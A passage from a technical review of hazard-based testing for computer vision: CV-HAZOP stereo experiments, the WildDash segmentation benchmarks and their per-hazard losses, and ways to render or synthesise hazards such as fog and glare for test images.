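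The next table shows the results. A positive value means more errors under the mask named first. For comparisons with random boxes, each value is the average over the 100 sets of boxes.

| Comparison | SAD | CEN | SGBM | CVF | PM | SCAA | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline, whole image | 4.79 | 5.95 | 4.89 | 2.19 | 4.03 | 0.87 | 9.64 |
| Box, whole image | 4.00 | 5.72 | 4.92 | 2.50 | 4.01 | 0.84 | 9.43 |
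| Outline, random boxes | 4.40 | 4.98 | 4.16 | 2.36 | 3.21 | 1.28 | 8.53 |
| Box, random boxes | 3.55 | 4.70 | 4.15 | 2.48 | 3.37 | 1.40 | 8.23 |
| Outline, box | 4.54 | 3.22 | 2.74 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 4.89 |
| Random boxes, whole image | 0.46 | 0.08 | −0.33 | −1.17 | −0.81 | −1.18 | −1.10 |

Five of the six algorithms made significantly more errors in the boxes around hazards than in random boxes of the same size. Errors in the random boxes did not differ significantly from errors in the whole image, and Zendel and his co-authors conclude that the null hypothesis of no difference "can be accepted". A non-significant result does not prove that the random boxes and the whole image are equally difficult, but it gives no sign that the choice of images or the size of the boxes caused the extra errors around hazards.

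SCAA shows the same tendency as the other algorithms, but none of its results are significant. Its ratio on Middlebury 2014 is 1.97, but that dataset contributed only 17 of the 98 annotated images. On the other two datasets, SCAA's ratios are close to 1.

The team also concludes that outlines are harder than boxes, but this is true only of SAD, CEN and SGBM, the three algorithms that delete results in areas with little texture. They also delete small isolated patches. Outlines may be harder for them because an outline around a blank surface contains mostly deleted pixels, while the corners of the box contain some that the algorithm could match. For the other three algorithms, boxes were about as hard as outlines.

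### Weak points of the experiment

In KITTI, only about 37 per cent of the outlined pixels have ground truth, because many hazards also disturb the laser scanner. The remaining pixels are probably the easier ones, so the true error ratios may be higher. But where the scanner returned a wrong distance, a correct answer from the algorithm counts as an error. The team considers the KITTI results much more erratic than the rest and writes that the missing data drastically reduced the dataset's value for the experiment. Yet KITTI supplied 62 of the 98 annotated images, so it has the largest influence on the significance tests. Middlebury is better evidence because more than 91 per cent of its outlined pixels have ground truth. In that dataset, 11 of the 12 ratios are 1.47 or higher.

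Zendel and his co-authors do not discuss how the experts' expectations may have affected the choice of areas. Someone who knows stereo vision expects a blank wall to cause trouble and may outline it even without a checklist. A control group that marked difficult places without the list would have shown how much the list contributed. The experiment supports the claim that experts can find difficult places with the checklist, but it does not show that they needed it. Specialists already knew about most of the hazards the experts found, such as lack of texture and occlusion. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues note in *UnrealStereo* (2016) that earlier work on the Middlebury benchmark had proposed separate scores for areas without texture, occluded areas and places where the disparity jumps.

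The experiment could include only hazards that were visible in the three datasets, at most 167 of the catalogue's 947 entries, so at least 780 were not checked. The team also did not publish error rates for individual hazards. With 236 outlines for up to 167 hazards, most hazards had only one or two examples, and a few very difficult ones could account for much of the average.

The pooled values of *z* have a statistical problem that the paper does not mention. To obtain them, the team combined the results of all six algorithms as if they were separate observations. But the algorithms ran on the same images, and a blank wall that defeats one of them will probably defeat others. With one result for each of 98 images, *z* cannot exceed

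√(3 × 98 × 99 / (2 × 197)) ≈ 8.6,

even if every image shows more errors inside the outline. The published 9.64 is higher because the calculation treats the 98 images as up to 588.

In the worst case, all six algorithms give identical results, and pooling them inflates *z* by a factor of √6, or about 2.4. Dividing by this factor gives a rough correction. The *z* for the outline against the whole image falls from 9.64 to 3.9, and the *z* for the box against random boxes falls from 8.23 to 3.4. Both remain well above 1.96, so the main result holds. The *z* for the difference between outlines and boxes falls to 2.0, which is barely significant.

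### The 2017 comparison

For the second audit, Zendel and colleagues compared whole frames instead of areas within them. The abstract mentions nine algorithms, but the paper lists eight: SAD, CVF, PM, a form of cross-scale aggregation similar to SCAA, RSGM (a relative of SGBM), ELAS, SPSS and MC-CNN. Only MC-CNN, which uses a neural network to judge how well two image patches match, relies on machine learning. It had been trained on KITTI 2012, one of the test datasets, so its KITTI results may be too favourable.

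A pixel now counted as wrong if its disparity was off by more than 4. Zendel and colleagues sorted the frames of each dataset into five groups by their share of wrong pixels: below 5 per cent, 5 to 10, 10 to 20, 20 to 50, and 50 or more. They then did the same for only the frames that the analysts had chosen as examples of hazards. In every dataset and for every algorithm, the hazard frames tended to include a larger share of difficult frames (20 per cent or more wrong pixels) and a smaller share of easy ones (below 10 per cent) than the dataset as a whole.

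This agrees with the mask experiment, but it is weaker evidence about causes because a frame can be difficult for reasons other than the hazard it was chosen for. The analysts also preferred images in which a hazard was strong and covered a large area, so some of the difficulty came from the selection. But Zendel and colleagues acknowledge that the area around a small hazard can outweigh it in a score for the whole frame, and they recommend labels within the images for future work.

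They also asked whether a few hazard frames could replace a large test set. For Sintel, they compared three selections of 13 of its 1,064 frames: random frames, the easiest frames, and frames with hazards. For each selection, they plotted how each algorithm's average error changed as they added frames. The hazard frames separated the algorithms about as well as a random selection of the same size. In *Supplemental Material*, Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2017) extend the comparison to the other four datasets, using 13 or 16 frames from each. On a poster about the study, Zendel and colleagues add that easy frames alone distinguish very little between algorithms.

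Hazard frames were thus not clearly better than random ones for ranking algorithms. According to Zendel and colleagues, their advantage is that they also indicate why an algorithm failed. If an algorithm produces a poor disparity map for the frame with a large glare spot, the glare is a likely cause for the developer to investigate.

The paper goes further and calls the difficult cases a representative subset of the whole dataset. They can only be representative of the differences between algorithms. The same study found that hazard frames are harder than average, so an error rate measured on them would overestimate the rate for the whole dataset, and even more so for ordinary driving.

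### Changing one hazard at a time

Besides being shinier than the road around it, a car is curved, may have little texture, and often stands in front of something much farther away. An outline around the car includes all these difficulties, so neither of the two comparisons could measure the effect of shine alone. Inspired by CV-HAZOP, Zhang and colleagues developed a program that renders the same virtual scene repeatedly while changing a single property.

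They chose hazards that contradict the assumptions of traditional stereo algorithms. Most of these algorithms look for the disparity map with the lowest total cost:

*E*(*d*) = Σ *E*data(*d*(*p*)) + λ Σ *E*smooth(*d*(*p*), *d*(*q*)).

The first sum runs over all pixels *p* and is low if the matched points look alike in both pictures. The second runs over pairs of neighbouring pixels *p* and *q* and is low if their disparities are similar. λ sets the weight of this smoothness cost, which the simplest algorithms leave out. A shiny surface looks different from each camera, so the correct match can have a high data cost. On a blank wall, many matches have the same low data cost. A fence has large differences in disparity between neighbouring pixels, and the smoothness cost penalises them even though they are correct.

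| Hazard | Virtual scene | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Glare and reflection | A television in a room | Roughness of the screen's surface |
| Lack of texture | Walls and ceiling of a room | Scale of the surface pattern |
| Transparency | A sliding glass door | Opacity of the glass |
| Disparity jumps | Bamboo, fences and plants | Size and position of thin objects |

In one example, Zhang and colleagues describe small changes in the shine of the television screen as a very big challenge for one of the leading algorithms, although the changes are hard to see in the pictures. Nothing else in the scene changes, so the shine must cause the additional errors. Unlike a single photograph, a series of such pictures can also show how much shine an algorithm tolerates.

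The program also removes much of the manual work. Once someone has labelled each object's material, it can mark shiny and transparent areas automatically because it already has every object's position. Zhang and colleagues used six virtual environments to produce 10,825 image pairs with these areas marked, compared with the 98 that the CV-HAZOP team annotated by hand. They also marked the same kinds of areas in Middlebury 2014 and KITTI 2015 to check their results on real photographs. This check matters because most of their images come from a fast rendering method designed for games, which approximates the light paths that produce reflections.

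The algorithms in the CV-HAZOP experiments are now mainly of historical interest. The six from the mask experiment date from 1998 to 2014, and none of them learns from examples. Zhang and colleagues included MC-CNN and DispNetC, a neural network that computes the entire disparity map from the two pictures. They note that a network of this type performs well on the shiny areas of KITTI 2015 after further training on that dataset. Training on suitable examples can therefore remove much of a listed hazard's effect, at least in scenes similar to the training images. Developers cannot use the 2017 ratios to predict how a current network will respond to glare or a blank wall, and would have to measure each hazard again for each new model. Zendel and colleagues later began to do this for semantic segmentation with WildDash, a test dataset designed around the catalogue.

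## Building a benchmark from the catalogue: WildDash

The AIT team built WildDash by starting from the hazards and looking for pictures that contained them, whereas an auditor looks for hazards in an existing dataset. *WildDash* (Zendel, Honauer and colleagues, 2018) describes a test dataset of road scenes for semantic segmentation and for instance segmentation, which outlines each car or person separately. Every ordinary test picture has a grade for each of ten kinds of hazard, so a developer can compare a network's scores on pictures with and without glare, for example.

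### Ten classes of hazard

The networks label single colour pictures taken from roughly a driver's position. The labels follow Cityscapes, a popular dataset of street scenes from Central European cities, so anyone can test a Cityscapes-trained network on WildDash. As in the stereo audits, the team dropped most temporal hazards and reworded the remaining catalogue entries for the task.

Ideally, each entry would have its own score. Zendel and colleagues found this impractical because real footage does not always contain enough examples of an entry, and because a picture often does not reveal the cause of an effect. Blur, for instance, may come from motion or from poor focus. They therefore grouped entries with similar effects into ten classes:

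| Class | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Blur | Motion blur, poor focus, compression artefacts |
| Coverage | Things that cover the road or change its appearance |
| Distortion | Lens distortion, as from a wide-angle lens |
| Hood | The car's own bonnet is visible |
| Occlusion | Another object or the edge of the picture cuts off an object |
| Overexposure | Overexposed areas, glare and halos |
| Particles | Mist, fog, rain or snow that reduces visibility |
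| Underexposure | Underexposed areas, twilight, night |
| Variations | Unusual examples of a class, such as a strange vehicle |
| Windscreen | Smudges, raindrops, reflections of the car's interior |

The catalogue sorts hazards by where they first occur, while these classes mostly sort them by how the picture looks. People can therefore grade frames by eye, but a developer whose network scores badly on blur still has to find out whether the lens, the shutter or the video compression caused the blur.

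### From dashcam videos to test frames

The WildDash images come from dashcam videos on YouTube whose creators had released them under an open licence or given permission. A video qualified if it was filmed with a forward-facing camera and showed at least one hazard, with some frames before and after it. The team picked about 1,800 frames with particular hazards in mind, and tried to include a mix of countries, seasons and road layouts.

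They then graded each frame "none", "low" or "high" for every hazard class. "High" means the hazard clearly affects large parts of the picture, or the appearance of people or vehicles. Any weaker effect is "low". The grades are a person's impressions, not measurements of a physical quantity such as visibility in metres.

The first version of WildDash contains only 226 of these and other pictures. The team published 70 with their ground truth and withheld the ground truth of another 141 for the benchmark. The benchmark also includes the remaining 15, which are negative tests.

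### Calculating the loss per hazard

WildDash scores segmentation by intersection over union (IoU). For each label, IoU is the number of pixels that have the label in both the network's output and the ground truth, divided by the number that have it in at least one of the two. If a car covers 100 pixels and the network labels 80 of them as car, plus 20 pixels of road, the IoU is 80/120, or 67 per cent. The mean IoU over all labels is called the mIoU.

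Let *N*, *L* and *H* be the mIoU on frames graded "none", "low" and "high" for a hazard. The loss is

loss = 1 − min(*L*, *H*) / max(*N*, *L*).

*L* appears twice because the team treats "low" frames as borderline cases. (The 2018 paper prints the formula with *N* and *H* swapped, which does not reproduce its own results. The WildDash website has a version that does, written as a negative percentage.) For overexposure, *N* is 32.2, *L* is 23.5 and *H* is 17.0, so the loss is

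1 − 17.0 / 32.2 = 0.47, or 47 per cent.

The table gives the results for a network trained on 18,000 images from Mapillary Vistas, a large worldwide collection of street scenes. The last column compares "high" with "none".

| Hazard | None | Low | High | Published loss | High against none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposure | 32.2 | 23.5 | 17.0 | 47% | −47% |
| Underexposure | 31.5 | 31.0 | 20.8 | 34% | −34% |
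| Hood | 32.9 | 27.8 | 22.4 | 32% | −32% |
| Coverage | 29.0 | 32.2 | 26.6 | 17% | −8% |
| Distortion | 31.4 | 28.2 | 26.8 | 15% | −15% |
| Windscreen | 31.8 | 28.5 | 27.8 | 12% | −13% |
| Variations | 29.0 | 30.7 | 27.9 | 9% | −4% |
| Blur | 31.0 | 28.6 | 32.8 | 8% | +6% |
| Occlusion | 26.4 | 32.1 | 30.4 | 5% | +15% |
| Particles | 30.2 | 29.3 | 29.3 | 3% | −3% |

Zendel and colleagues list blur as a high-impact hazard, but their figures do not support this. The network scored higher on strongly blurred frames than on sharp ones, and the published loss of 8 per cent comes from the slightly blurred frames.

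The formula is biased towards finding a loss. Because *L* is in both the numerator and the denominator, the result can never be negative, and it is zero only if the score stays level or rises from "none" to "low" to "high". If a hazard had no effect and the three scores differed only by chance, five of their six possible orders would still produce a loss. The small losses at the bottom of the table are therefore weak evidence that those hazards have an effect.

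### Comparison with ordinary driving data

The team trained three networks of the same design and tested each on several datasets. All figures are mIoU in per cent.

| Training images | Cityscapes | Mapillary | WildDash benchmark | Negative tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 63.8 | 30.3 | 15.4 | 7.2 |
| Mapillary, about as many | 44.8 | 50.2 | 27.4 | 12.9 |
| Mapillary, 18,000 | 46.3 | 52.3 | 29.8 | 27.4 |

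The network trained on Cityscapes lost three-quarters of its score on WildDash. However, it also lost half on Mapillary, which mostly shows clear weather by day, so unfamiliar places and cameras probably account for much of the drop.

The best network scored 52.3 on Mapillary but only 29.8 on WildDash, and no single hazard class explains the drop. Even on frames without overexposure, it scored only 32.2. Those frames may contain other hazards or unusual roads, and annotators may have applied the labels differently in the two datasets. Using roughly six times as many Mapillary images raised the WildDash score by only 2.4 points but more than doubled the score on the negative tests.

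### How negative tests discourage guessing

The 15 negative tests fall into three groups of five. One group contains altered street scenes, for example upside down or with inverted colours. Another contains images of noise or almost nothing, such as a white wall. The third contains scenes outside the task, including an aquarium and a close-up of an anthill.

For each pixel, the benchmark accepts "void", meaning unknown, or any label that is still legitimate. In the upside-down street, a network may label the sky at the bottom as sky or as void. In pure sensor noise, only void is correct.

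On ordinary frames, predicting void counts as an error wherever the ground truth has a label, so a network cannot improve its score by marking uncertain pixels as void, but it can by guessing correctly. Cityscapes does not score areas without a valid label, so a network that finds roads and cars in an image of an aquarium would lose nothing there. A guess with a fair chance of being right improves the expected score, although a wrong guess also lowers the IoU of the label guessed. Zendel's claim in his dissertation that an improbable answer can only improve the score compared with admitting failure is therefore slightly too strong for IoU.

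A simplified example, which counts correct pixels instead of IoU, shows how negative tests change the incentive. Suppose that a network is unsure about 10 per cent of the pixels in ordinary frames, where 40 per cent of its guesses are right, and about 90 per cent of the pixels in negative frames, where none are. Answering void instead of guessing costs it 4 points on ordinary frames and gains it 90 on negative ones. According to the WildDash rules, the current benchmark weights the two kinds by their share of the frames, 81.4 and 18.6 per cent. The overall change is

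0.186 × 90 − 0.814 × 4 ≈ +13.5 points.

The rules mention a crude way to do this, replacing every label whose confidence is below a threshold with void. Entrants must treat all frames alike, and the organisers consider it cheating to handle the negative frames differently by hand. In 2018 the best baseline network was much less confident on altered and out-of-scope images than on ordinary ones, so a threshold would have caught some of its errors.

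Negative tests can also change how networks rank. *Automated Label Unification for Multi-Dataset Semantic Segmentation with GNNs* (2024) lists results for two networks, Uni NLL+ and FAN, on the second version of WildDash. Uni NLL+ scored higher on ordinary frames, 51.6 to 50.8, but FAN scored higher on negative frames, 34.4 to 29.0, and overall, 47.5 to 46.9.

### WildDash 2: more frames and unified labels

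The benchmark had only 141 ordinary frames, so some severity groups had to be small. *Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Zendel, Schörghuber and colleagues, 2022) presents a much larger version, with 5,032 frames selected from dashcam videos shot in more than 150 countries. Of these, 4,256 are public with their ground truth. The other 776 form the benchmark and include 144 negative tests.

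The new version also addresses disagreements about labels. *Robust Semantic Segmentation with Ladder-DenseNet Models* (2018) reported inconsistencies in the first version, such as between cars and trucks. A network loses points over a disputed label even if the picture contains no hazard. The team merged the labels of Mapillary, Cityscapes and the Indian Driving Dataset, and split those that the datasets define differently. For example, Mapillary has a label for cycle lanes, which Cityscapes treats as either road or pavement. WildDash 2 has a separate label for each of these two cases, so its ground truth can be converted to either system. The team also added "van" and "pickup", which annotators had previously put under "car" or "truck". The full list has 80 labels, but the leaderboard uses a shorter one based on Cityscapes.

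WildDash 2 adds panoptic segmentation, which combines the semantic and instance tasks. A network must label every pixel and also separate individual vehicles and people. The score is panoptic quality (PQ). A predicted segment matches a real one of the same class if their IoU is above 0.5, and

PQ = (sum of the IoU of all matches) / (matches + ½ × false segments + ½ × missed segments).

Suppose a street has four cars. A network matches three of them with IoUs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, misses the fourth and reports one that does not exist. Its PQ for cars is 2.4 / (3 + ½ + ½) = 0.6.

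### Losses and significance in 2022

The team trained one network on Mapillary alone, then trained a copy further on an equal mixture of Mapillary and WildDash 2 frames. They used the Mann–Whitney U test to check whether the differences between severity groups could be due to chance. This test ranks the frames from two groups together by score. If the hazard makes no difference, high and low ranks should be spread evenly over both groups. The test works on unpaired frames, unlike the signed-rank test in the stereo experiment.

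| Hazard | Frames graded "high" | Loss, Mapillary only (*p*) | Loss, mixture (*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 10.6% | 46.6% (0.0002) | 21.0% (0.0008) |
| Particles | 1.9% | 30.0% (0.0007) | 14.8% (0.0595) |
| Windscreen | 4.1% | 28.7% (0.0015) | 26.3% (0.0028) |
| Underexposure | 6.7% | 28.4% (0.0003) | 11.0% (0.0057) |
| Blur | 6.0% | 22.6% (0.0028) | 15.5% (0.0588) |
| Overexposure | 8.2% | 15.7% (0.0060) | 6.7% (0.0595) |
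| Variations | 0.5% | 12.3% (0.1502) | 6.1% (0.1115) |
| Hood | 18.9% | 8.8% (0.0694) | 6.3% (0.0191) |
| Occlusion | 41.0% | 3.3% (0.0202) | 2.6% (0.1165) |
| Distortion | 0.1% | 0.0% (0.0967) | 0.0% (0.0914) |

At the usual threshold of 0.05, seven of the losses are significant for the first network and four for the second. (The paper's text implies that hood is also significant for the first network, but its p-value of 0.0694 is above the threshold.) With ten tests per network, one or two chance findings would not be surprising. Under a stricter threshold of 0.005, which allows for the number of tests, five losses remain significant for the first network and only coverage and windscreen for the second.

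Training on WildDash 2 frames more than halved the losses from coverage, particles, underexposure and overexposure, but hardly changed the loss from windscreen effects. Overall PQ on the benchmark rose from 37.6 to 42.2, while PQ on Mapillary fell from 35.1 to 34.1. Zendel and colleagues cite the first network's "performance reduction" on WildDash 2 as evidence that the dataset is difficult, but that network scored higher on WildDash 2 than on Mapillary. Comparing the two scores is probably unfair because the WildDash leaderboard uses fewer labels.

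The two studies ranked the hazards very differently. Overexposure fell from worst in 2018 to sixth in 2022, while particles rose from last to second. The rank correlation between the ten losses in 2018 and those of the Mapillary-only network in 2022 is −0.03, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation, so a developer could not have used the first ranking to predict the second. The reason for the change is unclear because the networks, frames and scores all differed.

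### Results for newer models

Networks have improved considerably on WildDash as a whole. On the first version, the best 2018 baseline scored about 30. *MSeg* (2021) reports 48.3 for a network trained on seven datasets, without any WildDash images. On the second version, the best network in *Automated Label Unification for Multi-Dataset Semantic Segmentation with GNNs* scored 52.2 on ordinary frames and 44.6 on negative ones, but the paper doesn't give scores for each hazard.

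The public WildDash leaderboard for panoptic segmentation gives results by hazard, but as of 1 April 2026 it listed only three networks. Two are baselines that Zendel trained, according to WildDash's *Algorithm Details*. The third is the winning entry described in *Robust Vision Challenge 2020* (2020). Windscreen effects reduced the three networks' panoptic quality by 33 to 39 per cent, and particles reduced it by 22 to 42 per cent. None is a model from 2025 or 2026, so it is unconfirmed whether current models still lose as much on hazard frames.

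### Classifiers that look for hazards

Finding suitable frames by hand takes a lot of work, so the team trained ten image classifiers, one per hazard class, to assign the three grades automatically. They started from ResNet50, a standard network pretrained on general photographs, and trained it further on 80 per cent of the WildDash 2 frames. The table shows some of the results on the remaining frames, alongside the accuracy of always answering "none".

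| Hazard | Accuracy | Accuracy of always "none" | "High" frames graded "none" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variations | 94.4% | 94.0% | 3 of 4 |
| Hood | 93.1% | 61.7% | 8 of 206 |
| Overexposure | 91.4% | 85.5% | 27 of 90 |
| Particles | 80.0% | 92.7% | 1 of 23 |
| Underexposure | 78.5% | 85.9% | 1 of 68 |
| Blur | 53.0% | 51.3% | 17 of 63 |

Accuracy is a poor measure of these classifiers because most frames lack most hazards. The classifier for variations has the highest accuracy but did not grade any of the four severe cases correctly. The particle classifier is less accurate than always answering "none", but it is more useful for a search because it missed only one of 23 severe cases.

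The overexposure classifier flagged 116 frames, of which 104 were overexposed to some degree. Zendel and colleagues estimate that for six of the ten classes, the classifiers reduce the effort of finding relevant frames by a factor of about ten. They also suggest that a car could use such classifiers to assess how reliable its camera images are. The overexposure classifier missed 27 of 90 strongly overexposed frames, which would be a serious weakness in that use. The team also considers 5,000 frames too few to identify hazards reliably in arbitrary driving pictures.

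### Limits of the ten grades

Ten classes are few compared with the catalogue's hundreds of entries. "Particles" includes both fog and snow, which may affect a network differently. In 2018 the team noticed large variations within this class and planned to divide it, but it is still a single class in WildDash 2. The grades also do not refer to individual catalogue entries, so nobody can calculate WildDash's hazard coverage from them.

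Most frames contain several hazards. The shares of WildDash 2 frames graded "low" or "high" for each hazard class add up to 272.5 per cent, an average of 2.7 hazards per frame. A frame from a drive through rain at night, for example, may combine particles, windscreen, underexposure and blur, and a low score on that frame then counts against all four. The sharp frames used to measure the effect of blur show different scenes with their own mixtures of hazards, although the WildDash website describes a 10 per cent loss for blur as the expected drop compared with a similar picture without blur.

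Location causes the same problem. In 2018 the best baseline network scored 19.6 in tunnels and 31.3 in cities. Tunnels are dark, but they also have uniform walls and were rare in the training images. The network scored 20.8 on strongly underexposed frames, and the published figures do not separate the effect of darkness from that of tunnels. Snow on the road is likewise associated with certain countries and landscapes. To isolate one hazard, a tester would need frames that match in everything else, which are hard to find in other people's videos.

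People chose WildDash's frames, so the benchmark favours hazards that look difficult to people. *Exposing Semantic Segmentation Failures via Maximum Discrepancy Competition* (2021) tests an alternative in which a program picks the frames where two networks disagree most. On WildDash, this method found serious failures, many of which also affected other networks. But it would miss frames where both networks make the same mistake, and it does not identify the hazard that caused each failure.

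Finally, searching public videos can only find what someone has filmed. The videos contained few frames with visible falling rain, few very unusual vehicles and almost no strong lens distortion. The team added some artificial distortion in 2018 but left it out of WildDash 2 to keep the images real. As a result, only about five of the 5,032 frames have strong distortion, and anyone who wants to test for it will have to record or render more.

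## Producing test images for missing hazards

When no dataset covers an entry, a tester can record a new image, render a complete virtual scene, alter an existing photograph, or generate an image with a learned model.

| Method | Main cost | Control over strength | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Staging or waiting, then labelling | Good for a dirty lens, poor for weather | Someone must measure or draw it |
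| Render | Building the virtual scene | Exact | Exact, taken from the scene |
| Alter a photograph | A depth map or similar data | Good if a physical formula exists | Carried over from the original, and may no longer fit |
| Generate | Computing time and checking | Often only a word such as "foggy" | A label map that the picture is supposed to match |

Recording is the easiest method for dried mud on one lens (entry 916). The tester photographs a still scene with clean lenses, smears one lens, and photographs the scene again. The scene's distance map still applies.

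Fog is much harder to record. Nobody can schedule it, and fewer people drive or walk in it, so the pictures contain fewer objects to detect, as Mohamed and Huang (2026) point out in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*. Fog also weakens and scatters the pulses of the laser scanner that should supply the ground truth. According to *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026), real datasets typically omit the visibility, so a tester cannot tell at what fog density a program began to fail.

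Rendering has become cheap for anyone who can use existing scenes. Zhang and colleagues found game scenes for less than 50 dollars, some of them free, and their program rendered 30 to 60 frames a second with two cameras. But they had to repair the ground truth because the game engine left transparent objects out of its depth data. Testers must also decide whether the correct distance for a glass door is the distance to the glass or to the room behind it.

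### AIT's VITRO tool chain

*VITRO* (2013), by Zendel, Herzner and Murschitz, introduced AIT's tool chain for rendered tests, and their article for *ERCIM News* describes its steps. The tester begins with a domain model, which contains the objects that may appear, the lighting, the weather, the cameras, and rules for how these may combine. For example, a cup may stand on a table but not inside it. The tester then selects the relevant catalogue entries, and VITRO either adds them as further rules or checks afterwards whether they occur.

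Every free quantity in the model, such as a position or a speed, adds a dimension to the space of possible scenes. Trying ten values for each of ten quantities would take 10^10 scenes. VITRO instead uses low-discrepancy sampling, which spreads a limited number of points without leaving large gaps. For distances between 0 and 80 metres, one such sequence is 40, 20, 60, 10, 50, 30, 70. The distances tried cover the range fairly evenly whenever the tester stops.

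*An Experience Report on Requirements-Driven Model-Based Synthetic Vision Testing* (Murschitz, Zendel and colleagues, 2016) describes a solver for logical and numerical constraints that checks each sampled scene against the rules. If too many samples in a row break a rule, the solver constructs a valid scene itself. If it can't, the rules contradict each other. The solver's scenes obey the rules but are not necessarily evenly spread, so strict rules probably reduce coverage.

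Many of the sampled scenes look nearly alike, so VITRO groups them by properties of the 3D scene, such as how much of an object is visible, and renders only representatives of each group. According to AIT's 2014 poster, comparing local pixel features instead can easily give unwanted results. For example, two views of the same cup in front of different wallpaper might count as very different. But if the scene properties do not include glare, the only view with glare may end up in a group of otherwise similar views, and VITRO may never render it.

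For each chosen scene, the program produces the image, the exact depth of every pixel and the object labels together. According to *Model-based Test-Case Generation for Testing Robustness of Vision Components of Robotic Systems* (2013), this is done "with almost no manual effort", although someone must first build the domain model.

AIT published several small experiments. In one, which varied distance and angle, a home robot found a certain box in only a few orientations. Another tested an early version of a system that uses several cameras to inspect factory parts in free fall. According to AIT's poster *VITRO* (2016), errors in the measured shape increased for complex parts but did not depend on reflections or materials. Rendered tests can also show that a listed hazard hardly matters for a particular system.

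Murschitz and colleagues give a fuller account of a prototype that uses a single camera on a light aeroplane to detect other aircraft. They first rendered flights with nothing else in the air, so that any detection was a false alarm. They used five flight paths of 40 frames each for every combination of three kinds of ground and six kinds of sky, which gave 3,600 frames. Most of the false alarms came from city scenes, and adding haze to the renderings reduced them. Real air contains some haze and a real lens slightly blurs the ground, so the clear renderings may have been harder than real images. The team kept the haze in the later tests.

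Next, they moved six kinds of flying object across the picture, including an airliner, a glider, a hot-air balloon and a swarm of geese. The detector never detected the geese, and it missed slow objects more often than fast ones. It also performed worse on aircraft flying straight towards the camera.

The team made nine observations and considers eight verified. Some matched real footage. For instance, the result for slow objects led the team to a recording in which a hovering drone caused the same problem. Nobody had annotated the recording because nobody had thought it critical. The detector's design explained other observations, because it removes small patches, such as individual geese, as noise.

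The figure "eight of nine" overstates the evidence. The footage contained no mountains, so Murschitz and colleagues used houses instead. For the effect of haze, they cite only their earlier discussion of the renderings. They also could not tell how many faults the synthetic tests had missed.

### Adding fog to a clear photograph

Fog is the best case for altering real pictures because a simple formula describes it. For each pixel,

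*I* = *J* × *t* + *A* × (1 − *t*), with *t* = exp(−β × *d*).

*J* is the brightness in the clear picture, *A* is the brightness of the fog, and *t* is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera from distance *d*. The density β determines how quickly that share falls with distance. Mohamed and Huang define visibility as the distance at which *t* falls to 0.05, which is about 3/β. Meteorologists define fog as visibility below one kilometre, so β must be at least 0.003 per metre.

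With β = 0.02 per metre, visibility is about 150 metres. The next table applies the formula to a dark car (brightness 40 on a scale from 0 to 255) on a lighter road (120), in fog with a brightness of 200. The example ignores that cameras usually store brightness on a nonlinear scale.

| Distance | *t* | Car | Road | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear picture | 1 | 40 | 120 | 80 |
| 10 m | 0.82 | 69 | 135 | 65 |
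| 50 m | 0.37 | 141 | 171 | 29 |
| 100 m | 0.14 | 178 | 189 | 11 |
| 150 m | 0.05 | 192 | 196 | 4 |

A uniform white overlay cannot reproduce this. If a program used *t* = 0.37 for the whole picture, a car 10 metres away would be far too faint, and a car 100 metres away would have nearly three times the contrast it should. A tester might then conclude that a detector misses near cars in fog but detects distant ones well, when the opposite is true.

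The result therefore depends on the depth map. Laser scanners do not measure the sky, and Mohamed and Huang found that a method for filling the gaps in scanner data placed the sky 40 to 50 metres away. With β = 0.02, about 40 per cent of the light from the blue sky would show through fog that hides a building at 150 metres. They switched to a network that estimates depth from the picture alone. At distances the scanner could measure, this network was less accurate, with 81 per cent of pixels within 25 per cent of the true depth, compared with 97 per cent for the other method. But it placed the sky more than a kilometre away, far enough for any fog to hide it completely.

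Programs also often make fog blue, because they take *A* from the brightest distant part of the picture, which on a clear day is blue sky. Real fog droplets scatter all colours about equally. Mohamed and Huang measured more than 2,000 real foggy pictures, found nearly equal red, green and blue values, and made their artificial fog grey, with brightness in the measured range. In 440 paired comparisons, people preferred their pictures to those from an established method 93 per cent of the time.

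Even if people prefer a synthetic fog image, a detector may not respond to it as it would to real fog. *FogDrive* (2026), which tested ways of removing fog from images, reports that two standard measures of image similarity did not capture the features a vehicle detector relies on.

### Glare, lens ghosts and reflections

Simulating fog requires only the picture, a depth map, the attenuation coefficient β and the atmospheric light *A*. Glare and reflections depend on things that the picture does not contain. For example, the shape and position of a lens ghost vary with the lens design and the direction of the light, and the sun can cause a ghost even when it is outside the frame.

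Kučiš, Zemčík and colleagues, in *Overview of Simulation of Video-Camera Effects for Robotic Systems in R3-COP*, describe a camera simulator for the European project in which VITRO began. It needs six extra pictures from the renderer, which together show the surroundings in every direction. An ordinary photograph comes without them. The simulator spreads a ready-made flare pattern over these surroundings, cuts out the part that falls within the frame and adds it to the image. Kučiš and colleagues rate their lens distortion, dark corners and noise as sufficient for testing robots, but their lens reflections as insufficient. (Their conclusion nevertheless calls the reflections "acceptably realistic".)

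Shiny surfaces also require exact geometry. If a program gets the angle of a car door wrong by 1 degree, the reflected direction is wrong by 2 degrees, which puts the reflection off by 0.7 metres at a distance of 20 metres from the door. In a stereo pair, the highlight must also shift correctly between the two images. A program that pastes the same bright spot onto the same part of the car in both images can produce the hazard in entry 482 but not the one in entry 481, which requires glare on different parts of the car.

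Developers still alter photographs in this way. *When Color-Space Decoupling Meets Diffusion for Adverse-Weather Image Restoration* (2025) presents 29,750 pairs of driving images for seven conditions, including glare, droplets and puddles, each at five strengths. The puddles have random shapes and lie on the area labelled as street, but the procedure doesn't ensure that they lie in dips where water would collect.

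Effects that arise in the camera's sensor are easier to simulate because they depend less on the scene's geometry. NRTK's *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision* describes a toolkit that tailors these effects to a specific sensor and plots a model's performance as conditions change.

### Generating hazards with diffusion models

Diffusion models learn to turn random noise into pictures, and they can add effects that nobody has written a formula for. *AtteConDA* (2026) describes two systems that start from a label map. DGInStyle generates a street picture from the map and a description of the style, and SynDiff-AD generates pictures with weather and times of day that a dataset lacks. Because the labels exist before the picture, the picture has to match them. If the model generates a bush where the map has a pedestrian, the ground truth is wrong for that picture.

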